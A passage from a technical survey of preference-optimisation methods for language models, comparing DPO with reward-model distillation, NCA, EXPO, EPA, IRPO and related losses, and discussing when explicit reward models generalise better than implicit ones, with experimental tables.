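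That practical loss is the distillation loss for whichever reward model the policy currently matches best, plus γ KL(π_ref ‖ π). Apart from a constant, this KL term is the average of −log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the reference policy. Minimising it is therefore supervised fine-tuning on those responses, which limits how much probability the policy can move away from them. Matching margins alone does not impose this limit. In Fisch and colleagues' tests, the KL term reduced the fall in probability of both preferred and rejected responses, even though it was computed on samples from the reference policy rather than on the preference pairs.

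Optimising for the worst case over a set of reward models offers no protection if none of them approximates the raters' preferences well. If the set is too broad, almost any change to the policy scores badly under at least one model, so the policy barely changes.

### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons, then used it to relabel all the pairs and to judge the final policies. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61 per cent of pairs. From the relabelled data they drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the set. A method that learned a misleading link between length and quality would score badly with the oracle.

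Every form of distillation beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less (p < 0.01). In that range, an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, generally did best. When longer summaries won at least 70 per cent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Fisch and colleagues report no significant advantage at 60 per cent, the setting closest to the natural rate. They plot the gains in oracle reward but do not state their size. Plain DPO with the KL term added still did worse than distillation, which suggests that the reward model's margins contributed more than the extra regularisation.

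Plain DPO did about as well on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which they had not biased. A Gemini model judged the responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the fine-tuned model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Single-model distillation against the fine-tuned model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Ensemble distillation against the fine-tuned model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
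| Single-model distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

The design of the summary experiment also favoured explicit reward models, because the labels came from a reward model built on the same base model as the ones used for distillation. A reward model of that kind could in principle fit these labels almost perfectly, which may not be true of human preferences. The experiment is good evidence that distillation can resist a known bias in the data, but the benefit of distillation over DPO seems small with ordinary data.

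### Overfitting and errors in the reward model

The reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, with the same loss, so it can overfit in the same way. Fisch and colleagues reply that any real-valued reward model gives finite targets. That is true but a weak defence, because a finite target can still be extreme. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 5 between two responses means the policy must change the odds of one over the other by a factor of 5 × 10²¹ relative to the reference model.

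A separate reward model lets the developer control overfitting independently of policy training. The developer can stop training the reward model when it best predicts held-out comparisons, and then train the policy towards targets that differ from pair to pair. In DPO, early stopping has to serve both purposes at once.

The reward model can also smooth labels across similar prompts, as in the earlier example of polite and blunt answers. A DPO policy can do the same, so distillation helps more than DPO here only if the reward model memorises less, perhaps because it is smaller or more strongly regularised. A developer could also divide the preference pairs into two halves and score each half with a reward model trained on the other, so that no target reflects a memorised label.

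Ensembles of reward models add protection only if their members make different mistakes. Fisch and colleagues saw no gain from an ensemble whose members were checkpoints from one training run. The ensemble with varied length biases worked better. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained to favour long ones. But building that ensemble required knowing that length was the problem.

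Distillation copies the reward model's errors, and a low β magnifies them. At β = 0.1, overestimating a reward gap by 0.5 makes the target odds 148 times too large. Offline training does limit reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward model. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) attributes reward hacking to training the reward model on fixed data while the policy's outputs keep changing. In distillation the scored responses are fixed too, so the policy cannot search for text with inflated scores. However, the reward model also never scores the trained policy's own outputs, so it cannot correct them.

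### Several rated responses at once

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) extends DPO to prompts with several rated responses. Its InfoNCA loss gives each of K responses a target share proportional to exp(r_i/α), where r_i is the response's rating, and trains the implicit rewards to reproduce these shares. With two responses, as α approaches zero, the shares approach 1 and 0 and the loss becomes DPO's. Like DPO, InfoNCA constrains only the differences between implicit rewards.

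Their other loss, NCA, gives each implicit reward r̂_i a target of its own:

−w_i log σ(r̂_i) − (1/K) log σ(−r̂_i),

which is lowest at r̂_i = log(K w_i). The best response has a share of at least 1/K, so its target is never negative and the loss works against displacement. If two responses have ratings of 8 and 7 and α is 1, the targets are +0.38 and −0.62. If the data contain only a label, the winner's target is log 2, but the loser's is minus infinity. NCA without ratings therefore supports the winner while still driving the loser towards zero.

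Chen and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, rated by GPT-4. The last column gives the win rate against ordinary DPO.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response against one other | 7.34 | 90.6 | |
| DPO, best response against each other | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1% |
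| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4% |

DPO nearly matched NCA's win rate when it used all four responses, so part of the improvement probably comes from the extra responses rather than the ratings. A test on reasoning problems used only labels, which isolates the benefit of NCA's separate targets. For a larger Mixtral model, DPO lowered the average score from 56.3 to 50.1 per cent, while NCA raised it to 57.9. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code, where good answers are rare and staying close to the preferred one matters, and suggest DPO may suit general instructions better.

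### Reweighting the labels

Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO keeps the DPO loss and uses the reward model only to weight each pair. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a margin of m, the weight is usually σ(cm)/σ(m), where c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. Averaged over many labels, this weighting sets the target margin for a close pair to c times the reward model's margin. However, weighting cannot give a pair with only one label a finite target, so training can still widen that pair's margin indefinitely.

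Making close preferences look stronger seems to be the opposite of what is needed when the losing response is also good. At c = 4 and β = 0.1, a margin of 0.1 would require odds of 55 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under distillation. But the weights also discount labels that contradict the reward model. With a reward margin of 2 and c = 4, such a label has a weight of about 0.003, while one that agrees has a weight of 1.13. The method may therefore work largely by filtering out label noise, in which case it would also discard sincere minority preferences.

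Clear pairs are damped much less. To keep training stable, Rho gives full weight to labels that contradict the reward model by more than a set threshold. For pairs beyond that threshold, damping lowers the target margin by at most log 2, or about 0.69.

The experiments fit this reading. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries and measured net win rates (wins minus losses). Against the untrained model, amplifying close pairs alone scored 80 to 83 points, damping clear pairs alone scored 48 to 52, and plain DPO scored 42 to 45. The full method beat DPO by 31 to 35 points, but it beat β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch without a separate reward model, by only 2 to 11. Rho cautions that these results cover one model family and one task.

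### Matching rewards on fresh samples

*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) applies margin matching to the policy's own outputs. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, usually 16. GIFT standardises the explicit rewards and the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) separately within each group, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then minimises the squared difference between the standardised values. Standardising removes the unknown constant and β from the loss.

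β returns at the optimum, where it equals the standard deviation of the explicit reward divided by that of the log-ratio. Every positive β gives zero loss, and Wang acknowledges that the theory does not determine which one training reaches. In practice, the distance from the reference must therefore depend on the details of training.

Wang compared GIFT with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also uses fresh samples, so the results do not show how either compares with DPO. With a learned reward and a seven-billion-parameter model, GIFT scored 34 points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval, but its responses were almost twice as long. Controlling for length reduced the lead to 13 points. Learned reward models often score longer responses higher, and Wang had already tried to correct for this by dividing the reward by the square root of each response's length.

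### One β for two settings

Distillation stops the policy from overshooting the RLHF optimum but doesn't change the optimum itself. The target still has τ and λ both equal to β, so at low β even a perfect reward model leads to a policy that almost always chooses the response preferred by a small majority.

The related methods keep the same tie. InfoNCA appears to have two settings, but its optimum depends only on the product αβ, and GIFT's optimum has a single β for each prompt. Separating the two settings would take only a small change to the distillation loss:

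( Δr − τ log( π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) ) + λ log( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )².

This is the squared-error counterpart of Soft Preference Learning, and its optimum is the two-parameter target. A developer could then use the reward scores already computed for ordinary distillation to weaken the influence of a poor prior without also sharpening the output distribution.

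## New losses that need no separate reward model

Distillation keeps DPO's optimum and changes how training approaches it. Other researchers think DPO's loss is at fault and propose replacements that still train directly on preference pairs. Hu and colleagues make the most general version of this argument. In the name of their method, explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), "explicit" refers to the regularisation, as EXPO has no explicit reward. In DPO, the pull towards the reference policy comes from the derivation that replaces the reward with a log-ratio, whereas EXPO writes this pull directly into the loss.

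### The same penalty for good and bad references

Hu and colleagues consider all losses of the form

ψ( μ( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − μ( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

where μ is an increasing function and ψ has no more than one dip. DPO and IPO both use the logarithm for μ, and f-DPO uses other functions.

They first argue that these losses cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without harming it on prompts where the reference is already ideal. Their ideal policy generates each response with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's reward, so the ratio of its probabilities for any two responses equals the odds that raters prefer the first to the second.

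Suppose two prompts each have two possible answers, and on both prompts two thirds of raters prefer the first answer. The reference model already gives that answer a probability of 67 per cent on the first prompt, but 50 per cent on the second. DPO's optimum multiplies the answer's odds by 2^(1/β) on both prompts. At β = 1, this matches the raters on the second prompt, raising the probability from 50 to 67 per cent, but overshoots on the first, raising it from 67 to 80 per cent.

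The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that:

- each prompt has a single pair of responses, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model without being unanimous;
- the reference is ideal on some prompts and not on others;
- at least one prompt of each kind has the same split among raters.

For a given prompt, the average loss depends on the policy only through the gap between the two μ terms. The best gap depends only on how the raters split, so two prompts with the same split have the same best gap. Improving the policy on the prompt where it was poor requires a nonzero gap, so the policy must also change on the prompt where it was ideal. The third assumption is unnecessary for DPO, because the best gap is zero only when raters split evenly.

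The proof treats each prompt separately and assumes exact minimisation and enough labels to reveal the split. Early stopping would make both changes smaller, but it would not identify which reference should stay unchanged.

As with sharpening in general, the change is harmful only if the policy should reproduce the raters' range of opinion.

### Two interpolation criteria

The second charge concerns what happens as the penalty for leaving the reference vanishes. Hu and colleagues define two criteria for a loss with one trade-off parameter. Both require the best policy to approach the reference at one end of the parameter's range and to lie between the two extremes elsewhere. They differ at the other end:

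- under the strong interpolation criterion, the policy approaches the ideal policy, with its full spread of responses;
- under the weak interpolation criterion, it approaches a policy that always gives the single most preferred response.

DPO meets the weak criterion if the labels for every pair in the data include some disagreement. If each pair has only one label, DPO meets neither criterion, because the minimum of its loss then doesn't depend on the reference model at any β. IPO still meets the weak criterion in that case.

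Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in the family meets the strong criterion, because none produces a policy that matches the raters' distribution. If the best change from the reference is finite, the resulting policy still depends on the reference. If it is infinite, all the probability goes to one response.

The theorem does not cover Soft Preference Learning, which weights the policy and the reference differently. The two-parameter target can in fact pass both of Hu and colleagues' tests if τ = 1 + λ. When the reference is already proportional to exp(r), the target is

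π_ref^(λ/τ) exp(r/τ) ∝ exp( (λ + 1) r/τ ) = exp(r),

so the policy stays where it is. At λ = 0 the target is the raters' distribution, and as λ grows it approaches the reference. Energy rank alignment has this target when its inverse temperature is 1. Both charges therefore concern DPO's tie between τ and λ, and a developer can answer them without giving up the implicit reward.

### The EXPO losses

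EXPO comes in two versions. Each has a single weight, written κ below, which Hu and colleagues call λ although it is not the prior weight. The compositional version adds two terms:

log( 1 + π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x) ) + κ E_ref[ −log π(y|x) ].

The first term is the DPO loss at β = 1 without the reference policy. Averaged over many labels, it is lowest when the policy's odds of producing one response rather than another match the odds that raters prefer it. The second term is a supervised loss on samples from the reference policy, like the one Fisch and colleagues added to distillation. It needs no preference labels, so it can also use prompts without them.

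The regression version compares probabilities. Let p(y_w, y_l) be π(y_w|x) / ( π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x) ), the chance that the policy would produce the winner if it had to produce one of the two, and let p_ref be the same quantity for the reference. The loss is

( p(y_w, y_l) − [ κ p_ref(y_w, y_l) + (1 − κ) ] )², with κ between 0 and 1.

The intended target is a weighted average of the reference's preference and the raters' preference, which is unknown. The loss replaces the raters' preference with 1 for the response that won, and so 0 for the one that lost. In the expanded square, the only term containing both the policy and the label is linear in the label, so it averages to the correct value over many labels. Each labelled pair therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and neither version has to sample from the policy during training. The same substitution would fail for a target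 in log-odds, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average.

When a prompt has two possible responses, the two versions have the same solutions under different values of κ. If the reference gives the first response probability q and a share s of raters prefers it, the regression version gives it probability κq + (1 − κ)s and the compositional version gives it (κq + s)/(1 + κ). Both versions leave the reference unchanged when q = s. With three or more responses, a single policy may not match all the regression targets exactly, except at κ = 0 and κ = 1, where one does.

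This preservation depends on having many labels. Suppose the prompt on which the reference and the raters both favour the first answer by 67 to 33 has only one label, and κ = 0.2. The regression version's optimum then gives the first answer 93 per cent if the rater chose it, or the second answer 87 per cent if the rater chose that instead. EXPO still has an advantage over DPO here, because its target is finite and the losing answer keeps some probability.

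The regression version also has trouble with long responses. Its slope with respect to the log-odds contains the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero when one response is far more probable than the other. If the reference gives the loser a log-probability 20 higher than the winner's, an ordinary gap between answers of different lengths, the slope at the start of training is about three billionths, and the pair has almost no effect. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens would reduce the problem, but Hu and colleagues leave that to future work.

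The ideal policy is also questionable for language because it is the two-parameter target with τ = 1 and λ = 0, which has no prior to favour fluent text. The strong criterion is therefore easier to justify for a short list of candidate answers than for open-ended text.

### EXPO in controlled tests

Hu and colleagues first tested the interpolation criteria on three responses. The raters' distribution over them was 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the reference distribution was 40, 40 and 20 per cent. With the trade-off parameter at 0.00001, EXPO converged to the raters' distribution, while DPO, IPO and a version of f-DPO gave all the probability to the first response. Even at β = 0.1, DPO's optimum gives that response 99.9 per cent of the probability.

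The second test had two prompts, one with an ideal reference and one with a poor reference. The table shows DPO's exact optimum for this test, calculated from the formula for π_opt.

| Prompt and response | Raters | Reference | DPO, β = 10 | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reference, A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.9995 |
| Ideal reference, B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
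| Ideal reference, C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Poor reference, A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Poor reference, B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |
| Poor reference, C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On the second prompt, raters like A and C equally, so DPO keeps the reference's three-to-one ratio between them at every β and never gets closer to the raters' distribution than the reference was. EXPO left the response distribution unchanged on the first prompt at every setting and improved it on the second over a wide range of κ.

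Both tests gave each response its own score, drew labels from known probabilities and trained to convergence. They confirm the theorems under the theorems' own assumptions, but do not show how much the difference matters in a language model.

### EXPO on real preference data

Hu and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and on film reviews, then used GPT-4 to compare their outputs with the preferred responses in the data. Both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, and on the dialogues they also beat two newer methods, SimPO and KTO. Hu and colleagues plot these win rates but don't give the exact figures.

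The reported figures are for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards longer answers.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
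| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| EXPO, regression | 14.6% | 20.3% |

EXPO and DPO won equally often, so EXPO's lead of 3.6 points comes entirely from the length correction. This suggests that EXPO's answers were shorter, which is useful but does not follow from either theorem.

The theorems predict that EXPO's outputs should be more varied. Hu and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each test prompt in the dialogue dataset and measured how much they overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. DPO scored 0.93, the compositional version of EXPO 0.90 and the regression version 0.88. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the three-response test. Both methods stopped far from their exact minima, and κ was above zero.

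Hu and colleagues argue that early stopping and similar constraints do not undermine EXPO, because they break DPO's link to RLHF and EXPO never relied on that link. This leaves the motivation for the loss intact, but the proofs of preservation and interpolation apply to exact minima, which a constrained model does not reach. Explicit regularisation may not be necessary. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *RePO* that a simple loss based on the ReLU function, which is flat on one side of a threshold and linear on the other, learned useful preferences without a regularisation term, although over-optimisation still occurred.

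### Why the Bradley-Terry fit can have several solutions

Hu and colleagues object to the policy at DPO's minimum. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO's loss may have many minima. Only one of them is the RLHF optimum, where the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

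Suppose a prompt has four responses and raters compare only A with B and C with D. In each pair, two thirds prefer the first response. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the DPO loss is lowest when A is twice as probable as B and C twice as probable as D. The data contain no comparison between the two pairs, so the following policies fit equally well:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
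| Policy 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Policy 3 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Enough comparisons between B and C would solve this problem. In general, the Bradley-Terry fit is unique and finite if the comparisons link all the responses and no group of responses wins or loses every comparison with the rest. A real dataset leaves nearly all responses unlinked, which is also why, as Guo and colleagues point out, the loss does not fix the level of probability.

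The loss would have a unique minimum if the reference policy could produce every response and we had unlimited labels on pairs sampled from it. So the question is whether a different preference model can do better with limited data.

### One winner against all other responses

Hong and colleagues replace the pairwise comparison with a contest among all possible responses. The probability that raters would put y first is

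p(y|x) = exp( r(x,y) ) / Σ exp( r(x,y′) ),

where the sum runs over every response y′. This is an energy-based model whose energy is the negative reward, though the distribution describes what raters prefer rather than what the policy generates. Fitting it means replacing r with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) and maximising the likelihood of the top-ranked responses. The likelihood is highest only when the fitted distribution equals the true one, and then the implicit and true rewards differ by a constant. The best fit is therefore unique and is the RLHF optimum.

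The proof assumes that only finitely many responses could be ranked first, and that all others have a reward of minus infinity. Without some such assumption, the sum may be infinite. Before training, for example, the implicit reward is zero for every string, so each term in the sum is 1.

The proof also requires the full distribution of top-ranked responses, but a dataset usually has only one winner per prompt. With only that winner, the likelihood is highest when the policy produces it every time. This solution is unique, which rules out minima where the winner has lost probability. However, it suppresses good responses that did not win, as DPO's solution does with a single label.

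### Energy Preference Alignment

The full sum is intractable, so Hong and colleagues approximate it with a loss called Energy Preference Alignment (EPA):

−log [ exp r̂(x,y_w) / ( exp r̂(x,y_w) + Σ exp r̂(x,y⁻) ) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The responses y⁻ include the rejected response or responses and some that the dataset gives for other prompts. These mismatched responses are almost certainly bad answers to x, and they cost nothing to label. If the rejected response is the only y⁻, the loss is DPO's.

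Adding mismatched responses changes how strongly training pushes each response up or down. At the start of training, DPO raises the winner's implicit reward and lowers the loser's with equal strength, 0.5 each. With one rejected and two mismatched responses, EPA raises the winner's with strength 0.75 and lowers each of the other three with strength 0.25. This should reduce the risk of likelihood displacement, although Hong and colleagues did not test for it. They describe the extra terms as a regulariser that stops irrelevant text from gaining probability.

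Hong and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, either with one rejected response per prompt or with all three. For each method, they kept the checkpoint, out of three, that scored highest on MT-Bench.

| Rejected responses | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| 1 | IPO | 13.0% | 7.31 |
| 1 | EPA, 2 mismatched | 19.2% | 7.71 |
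| 1 | EPA, 6 mismatched | 16.6% | 7.57 |
| 1 | DPO with a fixed margin | 22.3% | 7.67 |
| 1 | EPA with a fixed margin | 23.0% | 7.68 |
| 3 | InfoNCA | 17.3% | 7.50 |
| 3 | EPA, 2 mismatched | 22.0% | 7.58 |
| 3 | EPA, 8 mismatched | 24.5% | 7.19 |

EPA beat the corresponding method without mismatched responses in both settings. It also overfitted more slowly than DPO, whose MT-Bench score fell quickly after the first pass over the data, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second. When Hong and colleagues varied β, EPA scored higher than DPO when the trained policy was far from the reference policy, and their scores were indistinguishable when it was close.

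The results give less support to the theory behind EPA. In theory, the approximation error disappears as the numbers of winners and of suitably sampled alternatives grow. With one rejected response, however, increasing the mismatched responses from two to six made EPA worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. With three rejected responses, adding more mismatched ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the MT-Bench score. Requiring the winner to lead by a fixed margin raised DPO's score by more than switching to EPA did. When both methods used the margin, EPA led by only 0.7 points. EPA probably works because mismatched responses are useful extra training data, whether or not it comes close to the unique solution.

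In the abstract of the version they published in 2025, Hong and colleagues drop the claim about vanishing error and present EPA as a practical demonstration of the energy-based model. EPA needs more memory and computation than DPO because the model has to evaluate every mismatched response with the new prompt.

### Replacing a poor reference policy

A third proposal keeps the Bradley-Terry model and changes the reference. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, argue that if the reference policy is poor, staying close to it holds the trained policy back. They suggest staying close to the "winning policy" π_win, meaning whatever process generated the preferred responses, and lowering the reward of text that is typical of the "losing policy" π_lose. The objective is

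E[ r(x,y) − β log π_lose(y|x) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_win),

and its optimum is proportional to ( π_win / π_lose ) exp(r/β). This is DPO's optimum with the ratio π_win/π_lose in place of the reference.

Neither policy is available, so Jang and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a second model, the discriminator, to tell winning responses from losing ones. If the discriminator gives a response probability d of being a winner, the estimated ratio is d/(1 − d). The resulting loss resembles that of SimPO, which has no reference policy and requires the winner to lead by a fixed margin. IRPO instead uses the discriminator to calculate a margin for each pair, so there is one fewer setting to tune.

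The new reference is less like a prior than its derivation suggests. Suppose both responses in each pair come from the same policy ρ, and w is a response's win rate against that policy. Winners then have the distribution 2ρw and losers 2ρ(1 − w), so π_win/π_lose = w/(1 − w). Because ρ cancels, the reference no longer favours fluent text and is only a second measure of how well a response does with raters. At the exact optimum, IRPO would therefore have the weakness of any target without a prior, and in practice fluency has to come from the starting model and limited training. The discriminator is also close to a reward model, since it is trained on the same labels to score how likely a response is to win.

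The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with the length-controlled figure first. The last column is a version of IRPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | IRPO | IRPO, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, first dataset | 39.0 / 37.4 | 43.5 / 38.6 | 40.0 / 45.3 | 41.3 / 35.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, second dataset | 46.6 / 46.0 | 50.7 / 45.7 | 48.3 / 51.2 | 52.3 / 44.0 |
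| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 / 13.6 | 21.8 / 21.6 | 12.9 / 13.7 | 17.8 / 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 25.4 / 22.7 | 32.8 / 33.8 | 28.1 / 38.1 | 28.0 / 29.4 |

Jang and colleagues highlight a 15.4-point gain over DPO on the last model, from 22.7 to 38.1 per cent, but the gain is only 2.7 points after the length correction. The averaged version beat DPO on the length-controlled measure in all four settings, by 2.3 to 5.7 points, and SimPO beat both versions in three of the four. IRPO's clearest advantage over SimPO is faster tuning. Searching over all the hyperparameters took 11 hours, compared with 27 for SimPO and 6 for DPO, although a single IRPO run took 3.7 hours on 16 chips, compared with 1.5 for SimPO and 2.0 for DPO.

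Jang and colleagues also measured how chat training affected the Llama model's existing abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.1 per cent to 51.2 with DPO, 56.6 with SimPO and 54.6 with IRPO. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 62.4 per cent to 58.1, 54.6 and 60.1 respectively. Hu and colleagues want to prevent this kind of harm, where a model loses much of its accuracy on tasks it did well before training. However, their theorem does not explain these losses, because it concerns prompts in the preference data, whereas here training on chat prompts damaged mathematical ability through shared weights. EXPO's guarantee covers only the prompts in its training data, so it would not rule out such losses either.

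## Whether explicit reward models rank unseen responses better

DPO's implicit reward can serve as a reward model, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reuses it this way after DPO has finished. With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the implicit reward would rank responses exactly as an explicit reward model does. In most experiments, though, the explicit model ranks unseen responses more accurately, and researchers disagree about why.

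These experiments measure accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50 per cent. High accuracy does not guarantee good text. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a DPO run on Anthropic's dialogue dataset in which accuracy kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the policy's win rate peaked and then fell.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

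Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

On the familiar data, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52 per cent of experiments, so neither had an advantage. Both became less accurate on the other datasets, where the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one in more than 90 per cent of experiments. The gap was modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy about 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst.

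Two further tests with Gemma-2B separated changes in the prompts from changes in the responses. In one, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward ranked responses better in both tests. The change in responses matters more for RLHF, because the reward model has to score text from a policy that keeps changing. The explicit reward also led to a better policy when Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new pairs for further rounds of DPO.

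The explicit reward models trained for one pass over the data, while the DPO models trained for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. Lin and colleagues chose these settings by a search with the Gemma models on UltraFeedback, so the comparison is fairer there than on the other training sets.

### When one of the networks is too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when a network cannot represent what it needs to learn. They assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, and judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. The result depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the best policy.

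| True reward within reach | Best policy within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both networks have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

A prompt with three responses illustrates the middle two rows. A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The network represents C as halfway between A and B, so it can only score C as the average of A's and B's scores.

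Suppose the policy has this limitation and raters split evenly between A and B, which pulls the scores of A and B together. Raising A above C pushes B below C by the same amount, so the comparisons with C cancel out. The DPO loss is then lowest when each response keeps a third of the probability, whatever β is and however bad C is. RLHF with the correct reward can do better by making B unlikely. The network can represent a policy that gives A 87 per cent of the probability, C 12 per cent and B the rest, which raises the average reward from 0.67 to 0.88. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this change is only 0.07. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can stay stuck in such a case even when the pairs come from the current policy, at least with the sampling scheme they analyse.

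When only the reward model has the limitation, its best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so reinforcement learning keeps the policy at the reference. DPO reaches the true optimum, where C has a probability of about 0.002 per cent at β = 0.1.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes two other effects of a limited policy. DPO can reverse the order of preferences, and its result can depend heavily on which pairs are in the data. Both effects can occur with the same three responses. If the data compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C, the best fit puts A above C. C's score has to lie halfway between those of A and B, so C also ends up above B, although 73 per cent of raters would prefer B to C.

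Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually more limited than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect the rewards that later tokens are likely to bring. This is harder to learn with a network of the same size. They tested the theory on GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters by freezing part of either the policy or the reward model, and the results matched the theory's prediction of which would do better. Since they created the limitations themselves, the experiment does not show which limitation is more common in ordinary training.

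### A sparse reward over two tokens

Even when both networks can represent what they need, one may need more data to learn it. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two tokens, a and then b. A list of d features, ψ(a), describes the first token, and the reward is

r(a,b) = β [ s · ψ(a) + f(a,b) ].

The vector s holds one weight for each feature, but only k of the d weights are nonzero, so most features of the first token have no direct effect. The last term, f(a,b), is a single feature of the complete response. It depends on the second token and, through a vector w with mostly nonzero weights, on the first:

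f(a,b) = f(b) + w · ψ(a).

The reward model sees the whole response, so it can read f(a,b) directly and has only the k nonzero weights in s left to find. The policy has to choose a before b exists. At the optimum, it multiplies the reference probability of a by the exponential of

s · ψ(a) + log E[ exp f(a,b) ],

where the average runs over the second tokens that the reference would produce. If the reference chooses b independently of a, the second term equals w · ψ(a) plus a constant. The policy's weights for the first token are therefore s + w, nearly all of which are nonzero. The policy has to learn about d numbers because the reward from the second token affects its choice of the first.

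When only k of d features matter, the reward model's mean squared error in reward gaps can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of labelled pairs. For DPO, Shi and colleagues prove that no estimation method can beat a rate of d/n once n is large enough. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, so the reward model needs about one-fourteenth as many pairs as DPO to reach the same error, provided the constants are similar.

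This advantage depends on an estimator that searches for the best set of k features, which is infeasible when d is large. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but its error is guaranteed to shrink only in proportion to √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is larger than roughly d², where d/n is smaller than √(k log d / n), so the theorems do not prove an advantage for the practical estimator. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator and has no built-in preference for sparse solutions. The proof also assumes that both models already have the correct weights for the second token.

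Real rewards may be less sparse than in the example. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a good reward model used 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of its features. At 5 per cent of 4,096 features, k log d is only 2.4 times smaller than d. The broader idea that a policy has a more complicated target than a reward model does not depend on sparsity, and an experiment by Shi and colleagues supports it. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs from a safety dataset, a GPT-2 reward model outperformed the implicit reward as the amount of data fell, at judging both which response was better and which was safer.

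### Earlier bounds on data and dimensions

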